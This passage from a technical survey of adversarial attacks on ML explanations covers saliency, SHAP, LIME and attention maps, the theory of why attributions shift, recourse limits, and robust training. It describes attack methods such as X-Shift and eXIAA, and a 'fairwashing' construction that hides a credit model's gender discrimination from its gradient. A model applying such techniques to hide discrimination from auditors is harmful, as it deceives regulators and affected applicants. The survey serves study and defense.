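The test covered 100 recordings, three detectors of computer-generated songs, and two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and LRP. The median PESQ score, a computed measure of audio quality with a maximum of 4.5, was between 3.77 and 4.43, compared with about 2.8 for an attack without the audibility term. Dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than sparse classical recordings, probably because it masks more noise. Using a fixed $\varepsilon$ for all recordings would not account for this difference.

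It is less clear how far the explanations moved. Kitłowski and colleagues report only rankings, based on a single score that combines how much the map changed, whether the class stayed the same, and the sound quality. An attack can therefore rank high because it sounds cleaner rather than because it changes the map more. The claim that the changes to the audio are inaudible also rests on computed scores, not listening tests.

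Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space and classifies an image by the closest text. The explanation is a heatmap of how similar each patch of the image is to a text such as "bench". Their attack, X-Shift, makes some patches more similar to a text the attacker chooses, such as "ground", and tries to keep the representation of the whole image close to "bench". They call the attacker's access "grey-box", but the method needs gradients, which are easy to get for CLIP because anyone can download its weights.

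In Babadi and Karimipour's comparison with standard attacks, X-Shift had a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale and ran for 400 steps. Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, the Jaccard overlap between the old and new top patches ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, which means that about 62% to 93% of the patches remained in the top set. The attack had a substantial effect on ImageNet, where the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55, but little effect on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, where it was at least 0.73. These changes are too limited to support their conclusion that an attacker can manipulate the explanations arbitrarily.

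Their test of the separate loss terms raises another doubt, because the heatmap moved more without the main term for moving it. The overlap was 0.79 with the full loss and 0.72 without that term. The version without it kept a second term that also pulls patches towards the attacker's text, which may be the reason.

### Attacks without access to the weights

An outsider often sees only a prediction and its explanation. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, show what is possible with these two outputs and a collection of other images. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and gives "cat" the second-highest probability. The attacker finds the photograph that the model most confidently calls a cat and requests its explanation. The attacker then takes the pixel values with the highest positive scores and blends them faintly into the same positions in the dog photograph:

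$$\hat x_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar x_i$$

Here $\bar x$ is the cat photograph. The method uses no iteration or gradients. Each pixel value can change by at most $\alpha$ times the full range, so $\alpha = 0.03$ keeps the perturbation within an L-infinity limit of 8, while $\alpha = 0.15$, the largest setting tested, allows changes of up to 38.

Pesce and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, on photographs from 500 ImageNet classes. They reported the summed absolute change in the scores as a percentage of the original total and compared it with the effect of Gaussian noise. The results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images, include the following at $\alpha = 0.03$.

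| Share of positive-scoring values blended in | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 40% | 59.9% | 48.8% | 105.8% | 52.1% |

On the transformer, the attack changed the explanation at least twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, it did no better than noise when it altered few pixels, and only moderately better when it altered many. The transformer's figures somewhat overstate the attack's advantage, because the attacked images differed slightly more from the originals than the noisy ones did. The percentage also depends on the scale of the scores.

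The model's confidence in the original class changed by less than 5% on average at most settings. Some photographs near the decision boundary may well have crossed it despite this small average, because the method pushes each image towards the class the model ranks second. A tester should therefore count the images whose predicted class changed.

An attacker on text has to replace whole words, so the changes can't be made arbitrarily small. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, attacked LIME explanations of DistilBERT, a compact language model that they had fine-tuned as a classifier. Their search first removes each word in turn and measures how much the predicted probability changes, which determines the order in which it tries replacements. For each position, it tests words with similar meanings and keeps the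 one that changes the explanation most, as long as the predicted class stays the same. In one description of symptoms, replacing "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked" reordered the explanation's top features. The search needs only the model's outputs, but on film reviews it would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

The success rate depended heavily on how the similarity between explanations was measured. Burger and colleagues attacked descriptions of symptoms averaging 29 words and counted an attack as successful if the similarity fell to 50%. The success rate was 100% with the measure they call Kendall's, 98% with the Jaccard overlap, and 2% with a weighted version of Jaccard. They also used each measure to guide its own search, so the perturbed texts differed between measures.

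Their formula for Kendall's measure counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. If one new word enters at the top and pushes the others down by one place, every position counts as changed. Burger and colleagues attribute the near-perfect success rate mostly to LIME's random sampling, which can produce such a shift without any attack. A tester can check for this by running LIME several times on the unchanged text and counting only changes larger than those between the runs. Replacing words also complicates the comparison, because "vomit" can't appear in the new explanation once "puked" has replaced it in the text. Burger and colleagues propose giving partial credit for synonyms.

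Tables raise a similar problem. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) points out that a feature that is either 0 or 1 can only change by a whole unit, so the small perturbation budgets used for images do not work. Other columns depend on one another. In a record of network traffic, the number of bytes limits the possible number of packets, so changing each column separately may produce a record of traffic that could not exist.

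Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, accept this limitation. They perturbed four security datasets, one of phishing websites and three of network traffic, by up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Their main models were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and XGBoost, which adds up many small ones, and they explained both with SHAP. Their attacks are designed to change the prediction rather than hold it fixed. One of them, ZOO, failed on XGBoost with the phishing data, where average accuracy was 0.980 under attack and 0.981 without it. Few predictions can have changed, but the SHAP scores still did.

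Their stability index measures how early the SHAP scores drift as the perturbation budget grows, not how far they move. To compute it, they divide the average drift at each budget by the drift at the largest budget, average these ratios and subtract the result from 1. An index of 0.5 means that the drift grew in proportion to the budget, and a low index means that most of it came early. XGBoost scored 0.111 on the phishing data, so small perturbations moved the SHAP scores nearly as far as large ones did. On encrypted traffic it scored 0.056, the lowest value the formula can give for the ten budgets they used, because the drift was already complete at the smallest budget, 0.033 standard deviations.

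The index can therefore rank the wrong model higher. Under a second attack on the encrypted traffic, XGBoost's scores drifted about ten times as much as the random forest's, but more gradually, and XGBoost got the better index (0.176 against 0.093). Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge the problem and recommend reading the index alongside the absolute drift. But the two models' absolute drifts are not directly comparable either, because XGBoost's SHAP scores are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities.

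An attacker can also pursue the opposite goal. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes perturbations that change the label a classifier predicts while the explanation still matches a reference. An auditor who looks only for unusual explanations would miss these perturbations.

### How a search can mislead

A weak search makes an explanation look stable. The simplest cause of a weak search is steps too small to add up to the perturbation budget. Rajhans and Khawarey attacked the predictions of a small neural network on network traffic with ten steps of varying size. The network's average accuracy was 0.776 with steps of 0.005 and 0.679 with steps of 0.05. A single step of the full budget gave 0.713, so the iterative attack with small steps was weaker than the one-step attack. Ten steps of 0.005 move a feature by at most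 0.05, a sixth of the largest budget, which is a simpler explanation than the one they give, clipping after each step. An attack on an explanation can fall short of its budget in the same way.

Running ZOO for more steps doesn't help when its gradient estimate is zero. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one feature slightly and observing the output. A tree model's output is constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so the estimate is usually zero and the direction of the step is close to random. On the phishing data, raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 made no difference to XGBoost's result. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, reduced the average accuracy from 0.98 to 0.36, so a tester who used only ZOO would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

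The gradient can also vanish at the start of the search. If $D$ is the squared distance between the old and new maps, it has its minimum value of zero at the original input, so its gradient there is zero. Cosine similarity has the same problem because it is at its maximum there. Adding a small random perturbation before the first step avoids starting at this point.

The opposite error is to report an unstable explanation when the prediction has changed. On ImageNet, Babadi and Karimipour report a largest change in any class probability of 0.004 or less as a sign that the prediction was stable. But when they ran standard attacks on two photographs, every attack changed the predicted class, even though the largest change in probability was only 0.0014 to 0.0061. The probabilities are spread over so many texts that a change of 0.004 may be enough to put another class first. X-Shift kept the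 class in the two-photograph comparison, with a change of 0.0003, but the ImageNet averages don't establish that it always does.

Comparing the predicted classes themselves avoids this error. The comparison should use the original network, since the softplus version may classify an image differently. It should also use the image as it will be stored, because saving to a standard image file rounds the values that steps of 0.5 produce, which perturbs the image again.

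## Why the explanation moves when the prediction does not

The searches succeed because a gradient can change abruptly between two neighbouring inputs while the score stays the same, as it did for the two patches of sky. In a fuller example, two features, $a$ and $b$, both count at every input:

$$S = \max(3a + b,\; a + 3b)$$

At (1.01, 1.00) the first expression is larger. The score is 4.03 and the gradient is (3, 1), so $a$ looks three times as important as $b$. At (1.00, 1.01) the second expression is larger, and the gradient becomes (1, 3) while the score stays at 4.03. A change of about 1% in each feature has reversed their order of importance. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) also reverses the order, because the path from the baseline to each point stays on that point's side of the line $a = b$.

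### Folds in the score

The graph of this score consists of two flat planes that meet in a fold above the line $a = b$. The score has no jump at the fold, but its slope changes abruptly there.

A ReLU network has many such folds. With one hidden layer, its score is $\sum_j v_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + t_j)$, and its gradient is the sum of the vectors $v_j w_j$ over the units that are switched on. At a fold, one unit's input $w_j \cdot x + t_j$ is zero, so switching the unit on or off there doesn't change the score, and the score is continuous. But even a tiny step across the fold adds the whole vector $v_j w_j$ to the gradient or removes it. The example above, $S = a + 3b + \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 2b)$, has one such unit. Switching it on adds (2, −2) to the gradient, which changes from (1, 3) to (3, 1).

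Deeper ReLU networks have the same structure. The score is linear within each region of inputs that activate the same units, and the gradient changes abruptly at the boundaries between regions. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that inputs near these boundaries are especially fragile. The point (1.01, 1.00) is only 0.007 from the fold.

### What the Hessian predicts

In a large network one unit usually contributes little to the gradient, so a substantial change requires crossing many folds. Many small jumps together resemble a smooth bend, which calculus can describe. The Hessian $H$ of a smooth score is its table of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. Each entry is the rate at which the gradient of feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ moves. Adding up the effects of all the features gives the first-order account that Ghorbani and colleagues use:

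$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

The score itself changes by

$$S(x + \delta) - S(x) \approx \nabla S(x) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

If the perturbation is perpendicular to the gradient, the first term is zero. The second term shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, while the change in the gradient shrinks only in proportion to the size. A small perturbation can therefore change the explanation a lot while barely changing the score.

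For example, the score $S = a + b + 50(a - b)^2$ is 2 at the point (1, 1), and its gradient there is (1, 1). At (1.005, 0.995) the gradient is (2, 0), which puts all the importance on $a$, but the score has risen only to 2.005. Halving the step halves the change in the gradient and quarters the change in the score. A linear model has a zero Hessian and the same gradient at every input, so the explanation can move only if the model is nonlinear.

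Measuring the Hessian of a ReLU network requires the same softplus replacement as the searches. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in a CIFAR-10 network and then retrained it, which left its accuracy at 73%. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, avoid the replacement by explaining the log-probability of a class instead of its raw score. The log-probability subtracts $\log \sum_j e^{S_j}$ from the class score, and this term is curved even where every score is linear. But the resulting Hessian contains only the curvature added by the softmax and misses the jumps in the gradient at the folds, so a search guided by it may overlook some of the largest changes.

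### One unit changes the scale, two can change the order

Ghorbani and colleagues use a single nonlinear unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, to explain why images may be especially vulnerable. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$. Relative to its original size, each feature's gradient changes by

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\; g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

Under an L-infinity budget, the worst perturbation is $\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which makes $w \cdot \delta$ equal to $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of $w$, the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that training keeps the L2 norm of $w$ roughly fixed, but the L1 norm can still grow with the number of features. If $d$ weights have equal size and an L2 norm of 1, their L1 norm is $\sqrt{d}$. That is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and about 388 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image.

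With random signs, the terms of $w \cdot \delta$ mostly cancel, and the typical size of the sum is only $\varepsilon$. So in this model, the worst perturbation of the larger image is about 388 times as effective as typical noise with the same budget. Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 explanations harder to disturb than ImageNet ones, as the calculation predicts, but they also used a different network for each dataset.

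The growth with dimension depends on the choice of norm. Changing every value by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation of L2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is longer for a larger image. If the L2 length of $\delta$ has a fixed limit, $w \cdot \delta$ cannot exceed that limit times the L2 length of $w$, however many pixels there are.

A more serious limitation is that the relative change is the same for every feature. A pixel with 2% of the total importance before the perturbation still has 2% afterwards, so the single unit's gradient map doesn't change once it is rescaled to sum to one. Ghorbani and colleagues also acknowledge that the same perturbation, $\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, is the most effective attack on the prediction. The single unit therefore shows how small changes to many pixels add up, but not how the ranking of features can change while the score stays the same.

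A perturbation can change the order of feature importance only if there are at least two units with different weight vectors. The gradient of $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$ is $\sum_j v_j\, g'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j$, a linear combination of the units' weight vectors. A perturbation that raises $g'$ for one unit and lowers it for another changes how much each weight vector contributes to the gradient, and so changes the relative importance of the features.

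In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues analyse such a network with perpendicular weight vectors. For a given L2 length, the perturbation that changes the gradient most points along the weight vector of one unit, the one with the largest $|v_j\, g''(w_j \cdot x)| \, \|w_j\|^2$. The perturbation that changes the score most points along the gradient, which is a weighted sum of all the units' weight vectors. If $h$ units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is $1/\sqrt{h}$, so the angle is 45 degrees for two units and 84 degrees for a hundred.

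Ghorbani and colleagues also measured this angle in their CIFAR-10 network for 1,000 images and concluded that the two directions are generally orthogonal. They plot the angles on a scale from 30 to 150 degrees for feature importance, and from 75 to 105 degrees for influence functions on 200 flower photographs, but give no averages. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost always lie within about 3 degrees of a right angle. If the measured angles for feature importance fill most of that plot's scale, the perturbation that most harms the explanation also shifts the score considerably for some images.

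An attacker can keep the prediction unchanged to first order by removing the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient and scaling up the rest to the full L2 budget. Even if the original perturbation was at 60 degrees to the gradient, the new one produces at least 87% of the largest first-order change in the gradient. The attack needs only one harmful direction perpendicular to the gradient, and an image has thousands of perpendicular directions.

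### How sharply the level set bends

Dombrowski and colleagues derive a bound that ignores changes in the gradient's scale. They consider the level set of an input, which is all inputs with the same class score. In two dimensions, it resembles a contour line on a map. The gradient is always perpendicular to the level set, and dividing the gradient by its length gives a vector $n(x)$ that records only its direction. Moving along the level set keeps the score constant, and $n$ turns only where the level set bends.

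Curvature measures how sharply a contour bends. A circular contour of radius 2 has a curvature of 1/2, so moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. A single unit has flat level sets, so its normalised map never changes. In the opening example, the contour for the score 4.03 consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner, where the gradient abruptly turns by 53 degrees.

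For two nearby inputs $x$ and $x'$ on the same level set, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(x, x') \le \beta C\; d_g(x, x')$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the level set between the inputs. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ is the sharpness of its softplus units. The theorem assumes that the network uses softplus, that the level set is connected near $x$, and that the gradient's length there is at least some positive constant.

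The proof first bounds the Hessian by $\beta$ times a sum of products of the layers' weight norms. Apart from its sign, the curvature along the level set is the Hessian divided by the gradient's length, so this bound and the minimum gradient length together bound the curvature. Adding up the gradient's turns along the shortest path then gives the result. Because of the division by the gradient's length, even a modest second derivative can turn the gradient a long way where the score has almost levelled off and the gradient is short.

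As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound goes to infinity, as the folds would suggest. The distance in the bound runs along the level set, so it can be much longer than the straight-line distance when the level set is strongly curved. Two images that look almost identical can therefore be far apart by this measure, and their explanations can differ greatly.

But an upper bound shows only that low curvature guarantees stability, not that high curvature makes an attack possible. The constant $C$ multiplies the weight norms of successive layers and probably overstates the real curvature by a wide margin. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar layer-by-layer bound and warn that such bounds are rarely tight in practice. The theorem also applies only to the gradient method and to perturbations that leave the score exactly unchanged, whereas a perturbation can change the score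 and still preserve the prediction. Explanations become harder to manipulate when developers reduce curvature by smoothing the network or penalising curvature in training, which is better evidence that curvature is a cause.

### Directions the data never take

Ordinary training does little to keep the gradient steady, because much of the gradient has no effect on the training error. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) assume that real inputs lie on a surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Most arrays of 150,528 numbers look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like photographs. Training determines the score on the manifold, and therefore the slopes along it, but leaves the slopes perpendicular to it undetermined.

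Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier with bounded gradients and any target explanation, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs for every input on the surface but whose explanation nearly matches the target. With scores rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between its explanation and the target is at most $m/d$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions of the surface and $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input. If photographs with 150,528 values varied in only 1,500 dimensions, the error would be at most 0.01. The result holds for the gradient, gradient times input and one version of LRP.

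Their example is a bank's credit model with three features. The original model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so its gradient shows that it discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third feature, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender looks negligible.

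This manipulates the model, not the input, and the new model's gradient is the same for every applicant. The model would therefore get a perfect result on any stability test of its gradient. But inputs that break the tax rule would reveal the manipulation. If the tax entry is 0.01 too high on the model's normalised scale, the score before the final sigmoid falls by 10, enough to reverse most decisions.

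The theorem matters for input perturbations because the target explanation may vary from one input to the next. Two classifiers can therefore have the same test accuracy even if one gives steady maps and the other gives very different maps for almost identical photographs. Small perturbations also tend to move inputs off the surface. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, on average 99% of a random perturbation's squared length is perpendicular to the surface, in directions where the training data never constrained the model. Anders and colleagues show only that low training and test error do not prevent erratic gradients in these directions, not that ordinary training produces them.

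Their remedy is to keep only the part of the explanation that lies along the surface. In the credit example, this gives about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, so the discrimination is visible again. For photographs, one would first have to estimate the surface from data.

### Attention maps move for another reason

Attention maps require a separate account, because they are not based on a gradient. A softmax makes the weights $A_1, \dots, A_T$ over the $T$ words or image patches add up to one. Their entropy, $-\sum_i A_i \log A_i$, is zero if one patch receives all the attention and reaches its maximum, $\log T$, if attention is even. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider the lowest entropy that a layer can reach, $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$, and define the layer's sensitivity as

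$$\max_{A'} \|A' - A\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Ent}(A') > \mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$$

They prove that this sensitivity falls as $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ rises. With two patches, a layer that can put all its attention on one patch can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the minimum entropy keeps every weight at or below 0.6, the largest possible move is from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28. If attention is perfectly even, the map cannot move at all, but it is again the uniform grey map.

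This result means that a higher learning rate can make gradient maps more stable but attention maps less so. Raising the learning rate tends to reduce the network's curvature, which made gradient maps more stable in experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues. But it also enlarges the weights that determine attention. As these weights grow, the minimum entropy falls roughly exponentially, allowing attention to become less even. In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, less even attention maps were also more sensitive. When the researchers replaced the softmax with attention weights that need not add up to one, a higher learning rate could stabilise the attention maps too. The benefit depended heavily on the activation function, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, gave good results.

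The proposition shows less than these experiments do. Its maximum covers every attention pattern above the minimum entropy, including patterns that no small change to the input could produce, and it does not require the prediction to stay the same. A low minimum entropy therefore allows large movements in attention but does not imply that they occur. The proposition also assumes a fixed number of tokens, so it does not cover attacks that add or delete words.

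### When the explanation ought to move

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the saliency map as an accurate description of a network that is itself sensitive, and this defence fits the opening example. At (1.01, 1.00), $a$ does count three times as much as $b$, but only for very small changes. If $a$ falls by 0.1, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.30 in the score, but the actual drop is 0.12 because the input crosses the fold. The gradient, though correct, would therefore mislead someone who can change $a$ only in steps of 0.1.

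We can also write the same score as $S = a + b + 2\max(a, b)$, in which the larger feature counts three times as much as the smaller. This same description is correct at both points, but a vector with one number per feature cannot express it. Some of the instability therefore comes from the form of the explanation.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a related limit for people who want to change a decision. Recourse means that a person can obtain a better outcome by changing their own input, for example by paying off a debt before applying for a loan again. Suppose the person can move at most a distance $r$ and is satisfied when a utility $u$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, wherever a satisfactory change exists, it points towards one:

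$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x), \quad \alpha > 0, \quad \|y - x\| \le r, \quad u\big(f(x), f(y)\big) \ge \tau$$

The definition is lenient. It does not restrict the length of $\phi$, accepts any satisfactory $y$ the person can reach, and allows any attribution where no such $y$ exists. The stability requirement is also lenient, because the attribution only has to be continuous and can change arbitrarily fast.

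Fokkema and colleagues prove that for every positive $r$ and every $\tau$, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The other premises are mild. Utility depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. Some change of output satisfies the person, and staying at the original output does not. The person may be free to change every feature, change at most $k$ features, or move only in certain directions, but they must be able to move along some line segment longer than $r$.

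The function $f(x) = x^2$ illustrates the proof. Let $r = 1$, and suppose the person wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right achieves this from any $x \ge -0.25$, and moving left achieves it from any $x \le 0.25$. Below −0.25 the attribution must be negative, because only a move to the left works, and above 0.25 it must be positive, because only a move to the right works. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. But recourse exists throughout that interval, so the definition does not allow a zero there.

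The curvature of $x^2$ is mild, and its gradient, $2x$, is stable. SmoothGrad also gives $2x$, so both are zero at $x = 0$, even though moving in either direction would increase the output. Smoothing or retraining the model to reduce its curvature therefore does not address this conflict.

Fokkema and colleagues give a realistic example, a website that rejects a profile photograph if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. The model squares the difference between the two average brightnesses, so it behaves like $x^2$. For one rejected photograph, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced flat maps, which gave the user no usable advice, even though darkening the background would have worked.

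Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the decision, always provide recourse in this sense but can be unstable. Suppose a model rejects every point inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The shortest way out from (0.01, 0) is to the right, and from (−0.01, 0) it is to the left. Both points get the same prediction, but the recommended direction reverses between them.

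The theorem shows only that some models have this conflict. Fokkema and colleagues prove that an unconstrained binary classifier avoids it if the accepted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted points stays inside the region. Every rejected point then has a single nearest accepted point, and the direction to it changes continuously. Linear models meet this condition, as would a model that accepted the inside of the circle and rejected the outside. Adding one quadratic feature to a linear model can reintroduce the conflict, so Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models used in practice.

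The conflict could affect many inputs even though few points have no unique nearest way out. In the circle example only the exact centre is such a point, and for unconstrained binary classification these points have zero volume in general. But Fokkema and colleagues argue that everyone close to such a point has a near neighbour with very different advice, and in extreme cases every input could lie close to one. A developer would therefore have to check how many real inputs lie within the perturbation budget of such a point.

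A stronger objection is that an attribution need not indicate which way to change a feature. For $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assigns $f(x) - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. At $x = 2$ this correctly shows that the feature lowers the output compared with the baseline. Fokkema and colleagues count it as a failure for someone with $r = 1$ who wants to lower the output further, because following the negative sign means decreasing $x$, which moves back towards the peak and raises the output. The theorem does not limit attributions for someone who only wants to know what the prediction depends on.

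Where the two goals conflict, Fokkema and colleagues prioritise recourse and try to keep as much stability as they can by changing the form of the explanation. In one proposal, they give people all the directions that work. In the $x^2$ example, someone at −0.3 would see only "left", someone at 0 would see "left" and "right", and someone at 0.3 would see only "right". The list still changes at −0.25 and 0.25, but close neighbours always share at least one option.

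The other proposal is to explain the decision with more abstract features in which the model is linear. For the profile photograph, the advice "increase the contrast" is correct whether the background is lighter than the person, darker, or equally bright. This works only if such features exist for the model and the person knows how to change them.

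## Training a model so that its attributions stay stable

Training determines where a network's folds lie and how sharply its gradient turns, so a developer can make attributions more stable by changing how the network is trained. One way is to attack explanations during training and adjust the weights until the attacks change the explanations less. The other is to make the network less curved, which doesn't require generating perturbed inputs.

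### Penalising attributions under attack

Ordinary adversarial training is meant to protect predictions. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, an algorithm searches within the budget for the perturbed copy $x'$ with the highest loss $\ell$, then changes the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on that copy:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x', y; \theta)\Big]$$

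Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, keep this min-max form but search for the copy that most disturbs an attribution:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\big\|_1\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')$ is the integrated gradients of the loss, with the original image as the baseline and the perturbed image as the input. It splits the change in loss from the original image to the perturbed one among the pixels. The L1 norm sums the absolute values of the pixels' shares, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

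Adversarial training is a special case. By completeness, the attributions add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$. If we replace the L1 norm with a plain sum and set $\lambda = 1$, the objective for one image becomes

$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'}\big(\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big) = \max_{x'} \ell(x')$$

Adversarial training therefore already gives some control over attributions, but only through their sum, in which positive and negative amounts cancel. If one pixel raises the loss by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the sum is 0 while the L1 norm is 10. Chen and colleagues prove that training with the sum and training with the L1 norm are equivalent for a one-layer network. In such a network, the worst perturbation pushes every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so there are no negative amounts to cancel the positive ones.

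Each round of training has two steps. The attack step uses gradient ascent on the penalty to find $x'$ within the budget, and the second step updates the weights with $x'$ held fixed. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, so both steps require second derivatives at many points on it. The IG-SUM-NORM variant combines adversarial training with the attribution penalty by maximising $\ell(x') + \beta\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\|_1$. The following results are for photographs of 17 kinds of flower, tested with the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues.

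| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-1,000 overlap | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% | 0.78 |
| Attribution penalty only | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% | 0.76 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% | 0.80 |

Adversarial training alone accounts for 48 points of the 58-point rise in overlap. Chen and colleagues suspect their optimisation was ineffective. On handwritten digits, the penalty was still between 10 and 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1. Training was also very unstable for deeper networks, which seems related to the second derivatives.

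A more basic reason for the modest gain may be that the penalty does not measure how far the map has moved. The earlier example of two patches of sky, with $S = \max(x_1, x_2)$, shows this when the penalty is applied to the score instead of the loss. When the input moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the map computed from a black baseline changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). But the integrated gradients from the first point to the second are only (−0.005, 0.005), because each feature moves by 0.01 and determines the score for half of the path. With a budget of 0.01, the largest penalty at the first point is 0.01, the same as for the linear score $S = x_1$, whose gradient never changes.

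The penalty therefore directly limits how steep the loss is near each image, but only indirectly limits how much the gradient changes direction. Chen and colleagues show that the coarsest approximation of the integral turns the objective into a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. *FAR* (2020) generalises the method with a formula that compares the attributions of $x$ and $x'$ under any chosen distance. If the baseline is $x$ itself, the original image's map is zero everywhere and the formula gives the penalty above. With a fixed black baseline, the formula would penalise the actual change in the map.

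### Protecting some pixels more than others

In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) object that Chen and colleagues treat equal changes at two pixels as equally bad, even if one pixel matters far more. They also want training to account for the class most easily confused with the correct one. They add two terms to the loss on perturbed images.

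The contrast term turns the integrated-gradients map of each class into a probability distribution over pixels, using a softmax. $P_{\text{true}}$ is the distribution for the correct class, $P_{\text{rival}}$ the one for its closest competitor, and $U$ the uniform distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_{\text{rival}}) - \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_{\text{true}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Minimising this term spreads the rival class's map evenly over the image and concentrates the correct class's map on a few pixels, on the assumption that an object usually fills a small part of a picture. That assumption suits flowers and traffic signs, but for a disease that alters the texture of a whole lung, the term would push the network towards relying on a few spots.

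The other term penalizes a change $\Delta A_i$ in a pixel's original attribution $A_i$. The penalty is $|\Delta A_i|$ if the two have opposite signs and $|A_i \, \Delta A_i|$ if they have the same sign. For a pixel with an attribution of 0.8, the penalty is 0.1 for a fall of 0.1 and 0.08 for a rise of 0.1. For a pixel at 0.2, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.02. A pixel's original importance therefore affects the penalty only when its importance rises. Equal falls get the same penalty whether the pixel is crucial or minor, which seems inconsistent with the aim of protecting important pixels.

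Sarkar and colleagues also equate $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$ with the difference between the two maps computed from a black baseline. These two quantities have the same sum over all pixels, but their values at individual pixels can differ. In the sky example, one is (−0.005, 0.005) and the other is (−1, 1), so the effect of the term depends on which one the software calculates.

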